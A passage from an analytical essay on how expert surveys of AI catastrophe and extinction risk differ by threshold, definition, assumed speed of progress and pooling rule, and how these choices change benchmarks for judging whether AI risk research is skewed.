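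Dietterich's more basic complaint was that most respondents were not performing a careful risk analysis and that nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Rewording the questions would not solve that. But participants in the 2022 tournament had to write out their reasons and still disagreed by orders of magnitude.

### How large a disaster counts

The same panel can give very different probabilities depending on how large a disaster has to be to count. In the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

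On these figures, the larger catastrophe is between 12 and 62 times less likely, but it would kill at least 800 million people. A 1% chance of that many deaths is an expected loss of eight million lives, while a 62% chance of 50 deaths is an expected loss of 31. Some disasters that meet the lower threshold would kill far more than 50 people, but a benchmark based on expected deaths would still depend mostly on how experts judge the rare, very large ones.

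Small disasters may also have different causes from extinction. Forecasters on the panel most often expected the smaller event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation less often. These answers could help set priorities for preventing an event that kills 50 people, but they don't show how likely each cause is to lead to extinction.

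The 2022 tournament asked the same people about two outcomes, catastrophe and extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of the population within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The time limit matters because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, says AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction from AI at 3%. Superforecasters gave 2% and 0.38%.

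Dividing the median extinction estimates by the median catastrophe estimates suggests that, if a catastrophe killed at least 10% of humanity, experts would put the chance of extinction at about 25% and superforecasters at about 19%. The two groups may therefore nearly agree on how likely such a catastrophe is to end in extinction, and disagree mainly about whether one will happen. If so, much of the gap between their extinction estimates would remain if the question asked about any smaller death toll, down to 10% of humanity.

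The Delphi study of 24 risks used a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the Forecasting Research Institute did. Its catastrophic level included harms such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and its panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of reaching that level by 2030. The Institute's panel of experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2030 at between 0.08% and 1%. The higher death toll may explain the lower estimates, since 10% of humanity is about 800 times as many people as a million.

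A comparison with the institute's smaller event, which needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, suggests that matching the thresholds would not bring the two panels into line. Experts gave that event a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 if it happens by 2050. Combined with the 62% probability that it happens by 2050, this implies a probability of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a level of harm that should be harder to reach, from one category of risk alone and a year earlier. The Delphi figures are means, come from people with relevant knowledge of each risk, and assume that nobody takes new measures. The Delphi experts may also have counted harm that builds up over five years, while the institute asked about a single event.

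### Extinction, disempowerment and concern

AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to its extinction questions to also cover futures in which people survive but humanity is effectively finished. It acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability its respondents assign to literal extinction. Some mentioned other outcomes in written comments, and AI Impacts suspects that extinction accounts for a small part of the total. It is therefore misleading to report the result as a 5% chance that AI kills everyone.

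Combining extinction and disempowerment in one probability also affects a benchmark for judging whether research is skewed. Suppose a researcher's 10% consists of 2% for extinction and 8% for disempowerment, and she thinks disempowerment would be half as bad. The expected loss is then the same as from a 6% chance of extinction. The two outcomes may also call for different research. Work on vaccines could prevent extinction by an engineered virus, but it would do little for people who had gradually handed all important decisions to machines.

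Asking how much concern a risk deserves creates a different ambiguity. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers about 11 scenarios, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues note that respondents may have meant that a scenario was especially likely, disastrous or both. A risk-weighted benchmark multiplies probability by loss, so it needs a separate judgement of each. Treating the percentages as expected harm would give false information slightly more effort than engineered viruses, even if every respondent thought the viruses would do a thousand times more damage.

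A precise definition avoids such ambiguity, but readers can forget what it excludes. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released them. Anyone who remembers the forecast as a 50% chance that a government will restrict an AI model would think this had already happened.

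### Conditions and deadlines

The institute asked about catastrophes under different assumptions about how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In its slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in its rapid scenario AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, and AI's share of the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause this century.

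| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

The rows differ because they state different conditions, not because of framing or disagreement between experts. But people who accept both figures for 2100 can still disagree about the overall risk if they expect different rates of progress. Ignoring intermediate speeds, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%, while someone who thinks it has an 80% chance would put it at 8.4%. A survey that asks only for the overall figure would make these two people seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they disagree only about how fast it will improve.

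AI's share of the total risk matters to anyone dividing money between AI and other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. A funder that spends half its budget on AI would have a skew ratio for AI of about 1.7 under slow progress and 0.75 under rapid progress. The risk from other dangers seems to stay about the same. Under rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause is 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. Under slow progress, AI's 2% risk makes up 30% of the total, which implies about 4.7% for other causes. These figures are approximate because they treat the medians as if one person had given them all.

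Some of the disagreement about AI's share comes from different ideas of what counts as an AI catastrophe. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI routes as substantial risks themselves. Two people could therefore expect the same war, in which armies use AI to choose targets, but only one of them might count it towards AI's share. A rule for classifying such cases would resolve this part of the disagreement without changing what anyone expects to happen.

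The speed of progress also affects some harms more than others. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, an increase of about half, whereas the probability of catastrophe by 2030 increases twelvefold. Moving from the slow to the rapid scenario therefore multiplies the benchmark's ratio of catastrophe research to cybercrime research by about eight. Combining the catastrophe estimate from one scenario with the cybercrime estimate from the other would give a ratio that is wrong for both.

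Deadlines cause a similar problem when a benchmark compares catastrophes with continuing harms, because a later deadline allows more time for both. In the slow scenario, extending the deadline from 2030 to 2100 raises the probability of catastrophe 25-fold. A harm that continues at a constant rate from mid-2026 would add up to about 17 times as much by the end of 2100 as by the end of 2030. If both are counted over the same period, the ratio of catastrophe to present harm rises by only about half. In the rapid scenario, where the probability of catastrophe rises tenfold, the ratio falls by about 40%. Most of the apparent increase in the importance of catastrophe research comes from extending the period for catastrophe risk while holding the amount of present harm fixed.

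### Which differences better questions could remove

Survey designers could remove differences in definition by agreeing on the cause, the threshold, the deadline and the assumed speed of progress, and they could still ask about more than one event. If each expert answered for several thresholds and gave a probability for each speed of progress, readers could calculate the figure they needed from one person's answers instead of dividing one group's median by another's. The Forecasting Research Institute already calculates AI's share of the total risk for each respondent before taking the median.

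Framing effects are harder to remove because there is no neutral format. Percentages may raise people's estimates of small probabilities, and odds with rare examples may lower them. Designers can assign formats at random, as AI Impacts does for its forecasts of AI progress, and publish the range of results. They could also ask the same person about a broad event and a narrower one, then point out any answers that rate the narrower one as more likely. A reader responding to the institute's plans in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggested recalculating the tournament's results without people who handle small probabilities poorly, or giving their answers less weight. The same reader favoured comparative judgements, such as whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than some familiar rare event. These would suit a benchmark that divides effort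 among catastrophes, because it needs only the ratios between risks.

The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question, so better wording would not close the eightfold gap between them unless the format had affected one group much more than the other. The tournament defined extinction precisely, yet its AI experts still disagreed widely with each other. A clearer definition might reduce disagreement more in AI Impacts' survey, where some researchers may have been thinking of human extinction and others of a world in which people live comfortably but machines make the decisions.

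## How the method of averaging changes the benchmark

The rule for pooling experts' probabilities hardly matters when the experts roughly agree, but when their estimates differ by orders of magnitude, common rules can give results more than ten times apart.

### Four rules and five experts

Suppose that *n* experts give the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. The mean adds them up and divides by their number:

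mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The median of *n* answers is the middle one when they are sorted from lowest to highest, or the average of the two middle ones if *n* is even. A trimmed mean drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest answers and averages the remaining *n* − 2*k*.

The geometric mean of odds starts from odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% has odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The rule converts each answer to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability:

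*o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)

*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = *o* / (1 + *o*)

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forecasting and information, suggests that this rule is most naturally seen as an ordinary average of the log odds.

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would not work, because the results for an event and its opposite would not add up to 100%. In an example from *aggregating forecasts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, two people put the chance of rain at 80% and 99%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain. Expressed as odds, their forecasts are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, and the geometric mean is about 20 to 1, which gives 95.2% for rain and 4.8% for no rain.

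The table uses five hypothetical experts, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 3%, 10% and 50%. It shows the combined estimate under each rule, and how that estimate changes if the most sceptical expert says one in a billion, or zero, instead of 0.001%. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest answers. The last column gives the share of effort that would go to catastrophe research based on the original answers, on the same assumptions as before and with a catastrophe a hundred times as bad as the present harm.

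| Rule | Lowest answer 0.001% | Lowest answer one in a billion | Lowest answer zero | Share for catastrophe research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.6% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 93% |
| Trimmed mean | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 81% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% | 75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8% | 0.13% | 0% | 44% |

For the same five answers, the mean is almost 16 times the geometric mean of odds. If the sceptic's answer falls by a factor of 10,000, from 0.001% to one in a billion, the mean falls by about 0.0002 percentage points. The geometric mean falls by a factor of 6.3, the fifth root of 10,000, and the share for catastrophe research falls from 44% to 11%.

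An answer of exactly zero has odds of zero, so it makes the product of the odds zero whatever the other experts answer. One person can therefore make the whole group appear certain that a catastrophe is impossible. Similarly, a single answer of 100% makes the pooled probability 100%, and if both kinds of answer occur, the result is undefined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from language models, uses 50% by convention in that case. The made-up group of 29 used earlier to compare measures of spread includes two zeros and an answer of 100%, so its pooled probability would be 50% under this convention, even though 17 of its members answered below 5%.

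If a tiny number replaces each zero, the result again depends on the number chosen. If two people in a group of 29 answer zero, choosing one in a quadrillion instead of one in a billion lowers the pooled odds by a factor of 2.6. A larger sample does not reduce this effect if zeros are just as common in it. If 5% of respondents answer zero, the same choice halves the pooled odds.

### The mean when any expert might be right

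The mean is exactly right when one of several alternatives is true and nobody knows which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance for the other, and both readings are equally likely, its overall probability is 55%.

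Someone who knows little about AI could treat experts the same way. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and cannot tell which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The gap grows as the low answer gets lower. If one engineer says a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing this year and another says one in a billion, the mean is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.001%. Most people would close the bridge, because the first engineer might be right.

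This reasoning suits a risk-weighted benchmark particularly well because the formula for the harm that research averts multiplies everything else by *p*. Calculating the averted harm from each expert's probability and averaging the results therefore gives the same total as using the mean probability once. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the split of effort based on the mean averts the most expected harm, whether returns are logarithmic or follow a power law.

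However, the mean depends almost entirely on the highest answers. In the example, the expert who says 50% contributes ten of the 12.6 percentage points, and the two most worried experts together contribute 95% of the total. If the other three all said zero, the mean would still be 12%. The mean also barely changes if a sceptic says one in a million instead of 0.1%, even if the sceptic has an excellent reason for the lower figure.

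The comparison with "Cambridge" is also imperfect, because only one city can be right, whereas experts' estimates need not be rival theories of which exactly one is true. A careful expert who says 3% may already have allowed for the possibility that the pessimists are right. Participants in the 2022 tournament had months to do this, but many respondents to a quick survey probably made no such allowance.

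### The median when some answers are careless

Careless answers affect the median less than the mean. If ten people in a survey of a thousand enter 100% by mistake when they mean zero, the mean rises by one percentage point, while the median moves by at most ten places in the ordered list of answers. An answer of one in a trillion has the same effect on the median as any other answer below it. Using the median also avoids the choice between averaging probabilities, odds or logarithms, because with an odd number of respondents the same person's answer is in the middle on every scale.

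However, the median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. In a group of 100 where 51 people say 0.1% and 49 say 90%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 44%. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the present harm, using the median gives catastrophe research a 1% share, even though nearly half the group put the risk at 90%. If two of the sceptics switched sides, the median would jump to 90%, and so would the share. Few real groups are divided this sharply, but the example shows why the median can be a poor guide to expected loss.

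When probabilities are small, a trimmed mean does not treat high and low answers alike. Leaving out only the lowest of the five answers would raise the mean from 12.6% to 15.8%, while leaving out only the highest would lower it to 3.3%. Leaving out both gives 4.4%, so trimming mostly discards the views of the most worried respondents. That may be reasonable if high answers are more likely than low ones to be careless, but trimming does not make the average neutral.

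Some evidence from ordinary forecasting supports the median. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) developed a weighted median for forecasts made over time, which gives most weight to those made since the last probable shift in opinion. They report that it outperforms standard methods and copes well with different kinds of question and forecaster. Part of its advantage may come from favouring recent forecasts, though, which would not help with a survey that everyone answers in the same month.

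### The geometric mean and new evidence

Statisticians have debated pooling rules for decades, and Genest and Zidek reviewed the options in 1986. Much of this work is a search for rules with attractive mathematical properties. The best-known property of the geometric mean of odds is that, when experts agree on how strong new evidence is, pooling their estimates before or after taking it into account gives the same result. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, only the geometric mean and its weighted versions have this property.

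Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%. Both then learn of a finding they consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten, which raises the first expert's estimate to 9.2% and the second's to 90.9%. The table shows the pooled estimates before and after this update.

| Rule | Pooled before the finding | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
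|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.5% | 77% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.1% | 50% | 50% |

The mean appears inconsistent here because the two experts are still given equal weight after the finding. On these figures, the pessimist thought such evidence about five times as likely as the sceptic did, so its appearance is a reason to trust the pessimist more. If the weights change accordingly, from 50–50 to roughly 17–83 in the pessimist's favour, updating first and then averaging also gives 77%. The geometric mean gives a consistent answer without changing the weights, but only by leaving out this evidence about which expert to trust. Its consistency is therefore a weaker argument for using it than it first seems.

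Tammet and colleagues more generally criticise choosing a rule for its mathematical properties, because which rule is correct depends on where the estimates come from. For instance, the geometric mean is exactly right for two people with separate evidence who each square the odds that their evidence supports, so that 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. It is also right if both people have the same evidence and interpret it correctly, but then they give the same answer, so every other average is right too.

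If experts have different evidence, the probability justified by all of it may be higher or lower than any average of their forecasts. Tammet and colleagues consider two models that start with a 50% probability and examine independent evidence, one a picture and the other a text. If each arrives at 80%, the two pieces of evidence together justify 94%, but any average of the forecasts is 80%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that a large class of averages, including the mean and the geometric mean, fails to make full use of the information behind forecasts whenever the forecasters can disagree.

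Correcting for this requires knowing where the experts started. In the formula that Tammet and colleagues give for two people with a common starting probability π and independent evidence,

combined odds = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − π) / π

Suppose that two experts both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. If they started from 50%, each has found evidence against a catastrophe, and together their evidence brings the probability down to 1.2%. If they started from 1%, each has found evidence for a catastrophe, and the combined probability is 55%. AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, so their evidence is far from independent and the right answer is probably much closer to 10% than to 1.2% or 55%. But there is no agreed starting probability for an AI catastrophe, so two identical estimates don't show whether to adjust them up or down.

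### How the rules have performed

The geometric mean has a good record on ordinary questions. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) pooled answers from about 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions on geopolitics, and found that it beat both the mean and the median. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122. (Lower scores are better, and all three rules gave more weight to recent forecasts.)

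Recent tests on language models give less clear results. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems predict events, pooled forecasts from its three best models. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.194 and the median and trimmed mean both scored 0.197, a difference much smaller than each score's margin of error of more than 0.02. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined repeated forecasts from an AI system and found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat the ordinary mean.

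These tests provide little evidence about catastrophe, partly because the rules give similar results for most ordinary questions. For answers of 30% and 60%, the mean is 45% and the geometric mean of odds is 44.5%. Tammet and colleagues also prove that with two forecasters, the rules' results always fall on the same side of 50%. A test that only counts how often a pooled forecast falls on the correct side therefore cannot distinguish them, even if one rule gives 5% and the other 0.001%.

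The way a test scores forecasts can also favour one averaging rule. *Agentic Forecasting* explains that the mean suits the Brier score because the mean's penalty is never worse than the average penalty of the individual forecasts. The geometric mean has no such guarantee. The table shows the penalties for the two experts who say 1% and 50%.

| Forecast | Penalty if catastrophe happens | Penalty if it does not |
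|---|---|---|
| The two experts' average penalty | 0.615 | 0.125 |
| Mean (25.5%) | 0.555 | 0.065 |
| Geometric mean of odds (9.1%) | 0.826 | 0.008 |

The geometric mean does better than the mean if there is no catastrophe and much worse if there is one. Below 50% it gives lower probabilities than the mean, so it will perform well on any set of questions where forecasters exaggerate the chance of unlikely events. Metaculus users had that tendency in the data above, but the experts' disagreement is itself about whether experts exaggerate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

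The logarithmic score penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this score, the geometric mean has the same guarantee that the mean has under the Brier score. Moving a forecast from 0.01% to 1% can change the logarithmic score a lot but barely changes the Brier score, so choosing an averaging rule by its past scores requires deciding how much such differences matter. For a benchmark, they matter in proportion to the loss, which again favours the mean.

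A common refinement, extremising, raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which moves the probability further from 50%. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments, including the one by Satopää and colleagues. Extremising is meant to correct for forecasters staying too close to 50% because each has only part of the evidence. Applied to the five experts with a power of 1.5, it would lower their geometric mean from 0.8% to 0.07%. That could easily be the wrong direction. If experts start from a very low probability and each one's evidence raises it to 10%, combining the evidence should take them above 10%, but extremising takes them below it.

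### Different trends from the same surveys

The choice of average also affects how much more worried experts appear to have become. Portfolio reports that between AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

If such an outcome were ten times as bad as a present harm that is certain, catastrophe research's share would rise from 33% to 50% using the medians, and from 62% to 65% using the means. A critic who believes the field has failed to keep up with expert opinion could accurately quote the surveys' medians to show a large shift, while a defender could just as accurately quote their means to show that little had changed.

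The previous pair of surveys shows the opposite pattern. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes from very advanced AI fell from 14% to 9%, and the proportion of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%. A benchmark based on medians would not have changed, although the mean fell by more than it rose a year later on the more direct question.

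The choice of average also affects how far apart two groups appear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median answer lay between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. Taking the middle of that range, the audience's median was ten times that of the 2023 researchers, but its mean was only three times theirs. These comparisons differ because a minority of researchers with high estimates pulls their mean up to more than three times their median, while the mean and median agree in a group whose answers are spread evenly around 50%. The gap itself means little, since the audience had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question.

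### Medians of scenario weights

Pooling scenario weights is harder than pooling a single probability because a benchmark's shares have to add up to 100%. Means of weights always do, but medians often don't. The six medians in the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues add up to between 70% and 82.5%.

Using these medians directly would make the field appear to over-study almost everything. If the field divided its effort among the six options in proportion to their medians, every option would still have a skew ratio between 1.2 and 1.4, because the actual shares would add up to 100% and the benchmark shares to only 70–82.5%. Scaling the medians so that they add up to 100% removes this error, but it may produce weights that no respondent gave.

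Scaling also fails to make the medians consistent when categories are combined. The separate medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%, which scaling raises to between 40% and 48%. But when Clarke and colleagues first added up each person's weights on the three scenarios, the median total was 50%. A field that devoted 49% of its effort to misalignment would be over-studying it according to the scaled medians and under-studying it according to the median total.

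The geometric mean, unlike the mean, depends on whether categories are combined before or after averaging. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example in which one expert assigns three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another assigns them 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric method multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and scales the results to total 100%, which gives 75%, 15% and 10%. Merging the last two outcomes before averaging would lower the probability of the first from 75% to 68%, even though neither expert had changed their estimate of it. With the mean, it would be 67.5% either way.

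A geometric benchmark leaves out any scenario to which even one expert gives zero weight. If every scenario has at least one such expert, all the averages are zero, so they can't be rescaled and the method gives no answer.

### Averaging before or after taking shares

When one person divides effort among routes to the same catastrophe, their overall probability of catastrophe cancels out, but for a group this depends on how the members' estimates are pooled. Suppose expert A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, with 20% of that risk coming from misalignment and 80% from misuse. Expert B puts it at 50%, with 90% from misalignment and 10% from misuse.

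One method is to average the experts' shares, which gives misalignment 55% of the effort, the mean of 20% and 90%. Another is to average the absolute probabilities first. A gives misalignment a probability of 0.2% and misuse 0.8%, while B gives them 45% and 5%. The means are 22.6% and 2.9%, so misalignment gets 89% of the effort.

Averaging absolute probabilities gives each expert influence in proportion to their overall probability. With *P* for an expert's overall probability and *w* for their weight on a scenario, the scenario's share is

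(*P*₁*w*₁ + *P*₂*w*₂ + … + *P*ₙ*w*ₙ) / (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ)

In the example, B has 50 times as much influence as A, so the result is almost exactly B's view. If A lowered their overall probability of catastrophe to 0.01%, A's opinion on which catastrophe is likelier would count for even less. Disagreement over P(doom) can therefore affect a benchmark that seemed not to depend on it.

The geometric mean gives a third answer. The experts' odds of misalignment against misuse are 1 to 4 and 9 to 1, with a geometric mean of 1.5 to 1, or 60% for misalignment. Pooling absolute probabilities also gives 60%, provided that the calculation treats misalignment, misuse and no catastrophe as three outcomes of one question. The results match because assuming that a catastrophe happens is mathematically like receiving new evidence, and the geometric mean gives the same result whether pooling comes before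 or after that update. The overall probability of catastrophe therefore cancels for the group as it does for one person. Pooling the odds of misalignment and misuse as two separate yes-or-no questions gives 66% instead, because the overall probability no longer cancels.

Suppose the field devotes 70% of its effort to misalignment and 30% to misuse.

| Method | Benchmark share of misalignment | Skew ratio of misalignment | Skew ratio of misuse |
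|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of shares | 55% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Geometric mean, all outcomes together | 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean of absolute probabilities | 89% | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Misuse appears neglected under the first two methods and heavily over-studied under the last, even though the two experts' estimates and the field's division of effort are the same throughout.

If the aim is to prevent as much expected harm as possible and either expert might be right, averaging absolute probabilities is the better method. The choice matters much more if B is right, because there is far more risk to reduce. With logarithmic returns, moving from the 55% benchmark to the 89% one would prevent additional harm if B is right and allow additional harm if A is right, and the amount prevented would be about 15 times the amount allowed. The conclusion still holds if we ask only which route is likelier given that a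 catastrophe happens, because a catastrophe would be evidence that B had understood the risk better than A, so B's scenario weights would deserve more trust.

The argument for averaging shares is that it gives each expert an equal say. If experts who assign a higher probability to catastrophe get more influence, those who exaggerate the danger gain control over priorities, and sceptics who know a particular route in detail lose nearly all their influence. P(doom) is also harder to estimate than the relative likelihood of two routes. The tournament's public survey suggested this, because a change of format lowered estimates of total risk and AI risk by similar factors and so changed their ratio little. Someone who trusts experts' comparisons more than their absolute numbers has a reason to prefer the mean of shares or the geometric mean, even if that means some more expected harm.

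The order of averaging makes no difference if experts' overall probabilities have no relation to their scenario weights. More exactly, averaging absolute probabilities gives a share equal to

mean of *w* + covariance of *P* and *w* / mean of *P*

where the covariance is positive if people with higher overall probabilities also tend to give the scenario more weight. In the example it adds 34 percentage points to misalignment's share. Its size among real experts is uncertain. The cruxes from the eight-week project by Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that pessimists may put more weight on misalignment, but a crux shows what would change people's minds, which is not the same as how they divide the risk.

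The two surveys of scenarios averaged different quantities, so their benchmarks are not directly comparable. The mean weights in the 2020 survey are averages of shares, so each respondent counts equally however likely they think a catastrophe is. The Delphi study averaged absolute probabilities of catastrophe, so a minority of very worried experts can largely determine the shares calculated from those averages. Averaging shares instead would require the same experts to rate every risk, which the Delphi experts did not do.

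## When a finding that research is skewed survives the disagreement

Expert disagreement undermines a claim that research is skewed only if it moves the skew ratio from one side of 1 to the other. Two invented fields illustrate when this happens. The first divides its effort between extinction and a present harm, so its ratio depends on the overall probability of catastrophe. The second divides its effort among routes to catastrophe, so its ratio depends instead on the weight given to each scenario.

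### Illustration: extinction and ten million deaths

Take a present harm that experts expect to kill 10 million people, and an AI catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people now alive. Research on both is equally tractable and has logarithmic returns. Since extinction would kill 800 times as many people, the benchmark share for extinction research at a probability *p* is

800*p* / (800*p* + 1)

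The table applies this to five estimates. The last column gives the skew ratio for a field that puts 60% of its effort into extinction research.

| Probability | Who holds it | Benchmark share of extinction research | Skew ratio at 60% of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Some superforecasters, several of whom went lower | 0.08% | 750 |
| 0.12% | Median sceptic after eight weeks of debate | 49% | 1.2 |
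| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2022 | 75% | 0.80 |
| 3% | Median AI expert, 2022 | 96% | 0.63 |
| 25% | Median summit attendee, 2026 | 99.5% | 0.60 |

(The sceptics and the summit attendees were also estimating some outcomes short of extinction, which the table ignores.)

When the probability rises 66-fold, from 0.38% to 25%, the benchmark share rises only from 75% to 99.5%. The median superforecaster, AI expert and summit attendee would all say this field under-studies extinction. The median sceptic would say it slightly over-studies extinction, and someone who accepts a probability of one in a million would move nearly everyone in the field to the present harm.

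The higher estimates point to the same direction of skew partly because of how this field currently divides its effort. If it put 90% of its effort into extinction research, the ratio would be 1.2 for the median superforecaster and 0.94 for the median AI expert, so they would disagree about the direction. The present harm's benchmark share also falls from 25% to 0.5% as the estimated chance of extinction rises from 0.38% to 25%.

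The turning point, at which each kind of research deserves half the effort, is a probability of 0.125%, or one in 800. It is the same under a power law, because two risks with equal expected harm and equal tractability get equal shares under any of the curves. Someone who finds one in a million the most believable estimate may still be close to the turning point. If she thinks the AI experts' estimate of 3% has a 4% chance of being right, her own probability is about 0.12%. The lowest estimates therefore reverse the benchmark only for people who are very confident in them.

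Counting future generations lowers the turning point because it increases the loss from extinction, while discounting speculative estimates raises the turning point. A reader might discount these estimates because people tend to overstate small probabilities, or because a guess about an unprecedented event deserves less weight than a death toll projected from data. The table shows both adjustments, with the discount applied to every probability.

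| Lives at stake | Estimates multiplied by | Turning point | Share at one in a million | Share at 0.38% | Share at 3% | Share at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | 0.125% | 0.08% | 75% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 8 billion | 1/10 | 1.25% | 0.008% | 23% | 71% | 95% |
| 8 billion | 1/100 | 12.5% | 0.0008% | 3% | 19% | 67% |
| 10 trillion | 1 | 0.0001% | 50% | 99.97% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
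| 10 trillion | 1/100 | 0.01% | 1% | 97% | 99.7% | 99.96% |

Ten trillion lives is 1,250 for every person now alive. Someone who counts that many lives as lost in an extinction would put half the effort into extinction research even if the chance of extinction were one in a million. For someone who counts only living people and cuts the extinction estimates to a tenth, the superforecasters and AI experts fall on opposite sides of the turning point, the probability at which extinction research would get half the effort. With those reduced estimates, the field that puts 60% of its effort into extinction research would have a skew ratio of 2.6 by the superforecasters' median and 0.85 by the experts'. Lower tractability has the same effect as discounting the estimates. If a unit of extinction research removes a tenth as large a share of its risk as a unit of other research does, the turning point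 rises to 1.25%.

### Illustration: a field that concentrates on misaligned AI

The other field puts 75% of its effort into misaligned AI and 25% into other routes to the same catastrophe, such as war and misuse. The table assumes equal tractability and logarithmic returns.

| Weight on misaligned AI | Skew ratio of misaligned AI | Skew ratio of the other routes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.75 | 0.31 |
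| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 1.25 |

The middle weight is the median total that respondents to the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues gave to the three misalignment scenarios. Someone who gives misaligned AI that weight would move a third of the misalignment researchers to other topics, while someone who gives it 80% would recruit a few more misalignment researchers.

Differences in tractability can reverse the finding even if the weights stay the same. If the person who gives misaligned AI a weight of 80% also thinks that research on it is half as tractable as research on the other routes, the benchmark share falls to 67% and the skew ratio rises from 0.94 to 1.1.

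### A rule for a robust verdict

A skew is established only if a topic's actual share of effort is above every defensible benchmark or below every one. Because the actual share is uncertain too, this means comparing two ranges. A topic is over-studied if the lowest plausible figure for its actual share is above the highest defensible benchmark, and under-studied if the highest plausible figure is below the lowest defensible benchmark.

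If the defensible benchmarks for misaligned AI range over 20–80%, only a share of research below 20% or above 80% would establish a skew. The range widens to 11–89% if tractability may differ by a factor of two in either direction, or to 6–94% under a power law with *a* = 0.5 and equal tractability. For a group of experts, the benchmark can also depend on the order of averaging.

A gap smaller than the benchmark's own range therefore can't be detected, though the field may still be skewed. If the people who give misaligned AI a weight of 20% are right, a field at 75% has a skew ratio of 3.75, but a critic needs evidence for that weight before presenting the skew as a finding. Without that evidence, the critic can still say that the field is skewed relative to a named group's estimates.

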